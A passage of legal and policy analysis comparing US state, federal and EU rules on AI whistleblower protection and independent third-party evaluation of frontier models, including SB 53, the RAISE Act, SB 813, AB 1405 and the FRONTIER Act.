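California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules, if they have reasonable cause to believe that either exists. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The transparency rules ban materially false or misleading statements about such risks.

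The second ground may be easier to use. An employee whose manager softened a test result before publication might struggle to show that the model could kill 50 people, but she may have both versions of the result as evidence of the change.

A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators, so the law would not clearly protect an employee dismissed for talking to METR, as Korbak says he was.

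If a dismissed researcher sues, she must first show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This would help her if the company claimed it dismissed her for mishandling documents. She can also ask for a temporary court order, and the judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

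Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company and update them monthly on any investigation. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credited the law with creating a secure channel and making companies post notices of employees' rights.

An economist or engineer who doesn't work on these risks falls outside the definition. California's general whistleblower law still lets these employees report breaches of SB 53, but it is little help to someone worried about a danger that doesn't involve breaking the law.

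### European rules for reporting breaches of the AI Act

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, since 2 August 2026. It protects more kinds of people than SB 53, including former employees, job applicants, the self-employed, and the staff of contractors and suppliers. It also protects organisations connected with the whistleblower through work, and counts cancelling a contract for services as retaliation.

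A whistleblower can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. She can go public if the authority doesn't act in time, usually within three months, or if she reasonably believes the public faces an imminent danger. Once she shows that she reported a breach and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove it had a justified reason for what it did.

Remedies come from national law, so they differ between countries. Many frontier AI researchers work in the United States. Someone in San Francisco could report to the EU's AI Office, but would probably have trouble using a European remedy against a Californian employer.

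### The Senate's whistleblower bill

In May 2025, three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report any breach of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill has no 50-casualty threshold, and whistleblowers could also report to members of Congress.

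She would complain to the Department of Labor first and could take the case to a federal jury if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay and compensation for other losses. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration.

The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both houses pass it first.

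### Three people with the same information

Suppose a developer publishes a statement that its safeguards hold, but three people know that internal tests broke them. One is an employee who ran the tests, another is a freelance contractor the developer paid to help, and the third works for a nonprofit evaluator that takes no money from the developer. Each reports the false statement to the proper authority. The developer then dismisses the employee, ends the contractor's work and cuts off the evaluator's access.

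| Does the law protect her? | Employee | Contractor | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, if her job covers these risks | Probably not, unless a court finds that she is legally an employee | No |
| EU directive | Yes | Yes | Probably, if the developer cancels a contract; unclear if it only stops inviting her |
| Senate bill, if passed | Yes | Yes | No |

The Senate bill defines an employer as whoever pays for a person's work, so it would not protect evaluators from developers that don't pay them. METR refuses money from developers, which makes it more independent but would also leave its staff without the bill's protection from those developers.

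Congress could close this gap by treating the withdrawal of access as retaliation. Developers might then hesitate to invite outside researchers because they could have to keep inviting them. A narrower rule could forbid developers to end access because a researcher reported to an authority, but let them end it for other reasons. Courts already make this distinction in cases about dismissed employees.

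Even that rule would not cover the usual case, in which evaluators publish their adverse findings rather than report them to an attorney general. SB 53 and the Senate bill protect reports to listed people, and the European directive protects publication only under certain conditions.

### Disputes over confidential information

A developer accused of retaliation can argue that the whistleblower mishandled secrets. SB 53 bars contracts and policies that stop a covered employee from making a protected report, but it doesn't specify which documents the employee may copy. A court would have to decide whether the company would have fired the employee for copying documents even if she had not made a report.

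US trade-secret law offers some help to all three people in the example. Since 2016, it has given immunity to individuals who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. The evaluator could therefore show the attorney general her evidence without being liable under trade-secret law, but she could still lose her access.

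The European directive also excuses a breach of confidentiality if the whistleblower reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to reveal wrongdoing. It doesn't excuse a crime such as hacking. The Senate bill protects only a "lawful act", so an employer could argue that copying the documents made the report unlawful. Under any of these rules, the whistleblower has to guess whether she is protected when she copies the file, because a judge or official decides months later.

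### Conflicting accounts of what is compulsory

Published accounts differ on whether any law requires outside evaluation. NPR reported in September 2026 that none did. But the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend wrote in *From Transparency to Oversight* that New York's RAISE Act imposes audit obligations, and the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a European requirement to use independent evaluators. The texts of the act and the code mostly support NPR's account.

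New York's original RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. She had made her signature conditional on amendments, and on 27 March 2026 she signed a version without the audit requirement, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also has no section protecting whistleblowers, who must rely on the state's general law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

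MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's law also ended up without an audit requirement, although the state's expert group on AI policy had recommended third-party audits.

Both state laws can still turn a voluntary promise into a binding one. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If they break their own framework, California can fine them up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that promised an evaluator 20 days with every major model would risk a fine if it allowed only four. It could avoid that risk by promising outside evaluation only "where appropriate", or by changing the framework and publishing its reasons within 30 days.

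The European requirement comes from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out steps developers can take to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code is voluntary, according to the chairs' statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Its safety chapter commits signatories to having independent external evaluators test their most capable models. A signatory can skip this if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already met the code, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* pointed out that even the first draft went beyond the AI Act, which doesn't provide for such tests.

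The think tank interface wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a developer had searched for four weeks without finding an assessor. The final exemptions are wider because a developer can also argue that its new model is similar to an old one. That argument is risky if the new model has a flaw that existing tests don't measure.

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and seek a fine if the company refuses. These experts don't depend on the developer's voluntary cooperation. But the office uses these powers for particular investigations, so they don't guarantee that anyone will test each model before release.

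### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. One of them, SB 813, creates a system for designating "independent verification organisations", groups with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The system is voluntary, as the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly leaves developers free not to hire anyone. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office accurately called it a voluntary framework, but also called it a landmark law establishing independent evaluations. A state agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria.

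Developers may want these audits anyway. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, having had an audit that met a recognised standard will count as relevant evidence, though it won't settle the case. This makes an audit valuable to the developer even if nobody reads the report, and gives it a reason to prefer an auditor who is unlikely to report anything unfavourable.

The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors can carry out a "covered" audit, which SB 813 defines as a check on the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, many tests of dangerous capabilities won't count as covered audits.

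CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a law that bars registered auditors from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with a company while auditing it. This rule would have prohibited the job talks that METR disclosed, if it had been in force and covered that assessment. An earlier version would also have required a 12-month gap between working for a company and auditing it, in either order, but legislators removed that requirement. The law also forbids auditors to retaliate against their own employees for whistleblowing, but it doesn't stop a developer from retaliating against an auditor.

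CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the two bills. A developer gives up little by supporting a voluntary system, but OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to that. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It too will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it.

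The bill would require a developer with more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years to have an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. A developer with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of spending would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, including for models used only inside the company.

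Verifiers could ask for access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and their reports would have to describe any important limits on access. They would report at least every six months to the developer and the department at the same time, so the developer couldn't get a finding removed before the government saw it. The developer would then publish a redacted version. If a federal official or a participating state attorney general thought the developer had removed too much, an under secretary at the department could inspect the original and rule on the redaction. The bill gives the verifier no right to request such a ruling.

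The under secretary could also order another assessment to reproduce an earlier one, like the repeat checks in Gujarat. But the developer would still choose its verifier. It could no longer threaten to go without outside evaluation, but if there were five licensed verifiers, it could threaten to hire one of the other four. The bill doesn't stop the developer from replacing a strict verifier, though the department might add a rule that does.

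| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Must a developer have outside evaluation? | Who chooses and pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | No, but it must describe its use of third parties | Left to the developer |
| RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | No, but it must describe its use of third parties | Left to the developer |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, published in 2025 | Only if it signs, with two exemptions | The developer appoints the evaluator |
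| SB 813 | Signed; criteria due by January 2028 | No | The developer may choose and pay, but not for a particular result |
| AB 1405 | Signed; registration from 2029 | No | Conflict-of-interest rules bind the auditor |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | Yes, above the spending and revenue thresholds | The developer hires the auditor and the licensed verifier |

None of these measures uses pooled funding. For the annual audit, the FRONTIER Act would ban any financial interest between auditor and developer and any fee that depends on the result. It would let the department set conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers.

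The bill also gives verifiers conflicting incentives. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This discourages false endorsements, but the bill weakens that deterrent by making verifiers immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Immunity may be necessary to attract firms that couldn't otherwise get insurance. It covers claims arising from a catastrophe, so it wouldn't stop a developer from suing over an adverse finding.

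The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), an earlier draft, put verification and whistleblower protection in adjacent sections. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that the FRONTIER Act takes up only one part of that draft. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section, so a verifier could insist on interviewing an engineer whom the bill doesn't protect. SB 53 and the Senate bill also don't list outside evaluators among the people an engineer can safely tell.

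The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. SB 53's protection for employees is outside all three. But if courts decided that the bill displaced SB 53's transparency rules, employees would lose protection for one of the two things they can report.

### Objections to compulsory evaluation

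Cost is probably the weakest objection for the companies these laws cover. If an annual audit cost $2 million (an invented figure), three audits would cost 0.6% of the $1 billion that a developer must spend before the duty applies. SB 813 also directs the state to accept reports prepared for similar requirements where it can, to avoid duplicate work. Delaying a release could cost a developer more than the audit fees, but the FRONTIER Act lets developers release a model without waiting for the verifier's approval. This reduces the burden on developers, but it also means a dangerous model could be on sale before anyone outside the company had assessed it.

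Critics can also say that audits turn into box-ticking, since a company with a weak framework could follow it perfectly and pass every annual audit. The bill's supporters would answer that licensed verifiers must judge whether the framework is adequate. King adds in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that the bill avoids writing detailed technical standards into law, where they would soon be out of date. Fathom, which helped draft the bill, expects competing verifiers to improve their methods because they are accountable for real-world outcomes.

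That reply depends on what verifiers compete for. The auditors in Gujarat also competed, and factories rewarded the ones who found no problems. The bill's standard, that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, also leaves a lot of room for a favourable reading. A verifier would have to estimate both, and the developer will always have a high estimate of the benefits to offer.

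Leaks to rivals are a more serious worry, since a verifier could see several companies' unreleased models. The bill would let developers require annual auditors to work on their premises and restrict their note-taking. Developers could impose narrower confidentiality rules on verifiers, and the public couldn't obtain the full reports through freedom-of-information requests. interface wants the EU to accredit assessors so that companies feel safe sharing secrets with them. These measures would reduce the risk but not remove it. Developers already accept some of this risk when they invite METR in.

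The profession's small size is a harder problem. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that METR, Apollo, SecureBio, cybersecurity firms and large auditors already have much of the expertise, and that a legal requirement would create a market and attract more people. Freedman runs Fathom, so he isn't a neutral judge of the bill. Still, it is reasonable to predict that the profession would grow, because guaranteed demand for evaluations makes it safer to start a firm or train for the work.

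But new firms would take years to build up. If only three verifiers had licences at first, the department might hesitate to revoke one, because the remaining two couldn't do all the work. Licensing would also give the government new power over evaluators. The under secretary would answer to the commerce secretary, as CAISI already does. A verifier that found a serious fault in a favoured company's model might then worry more about losing its licence than about losing its next contract.
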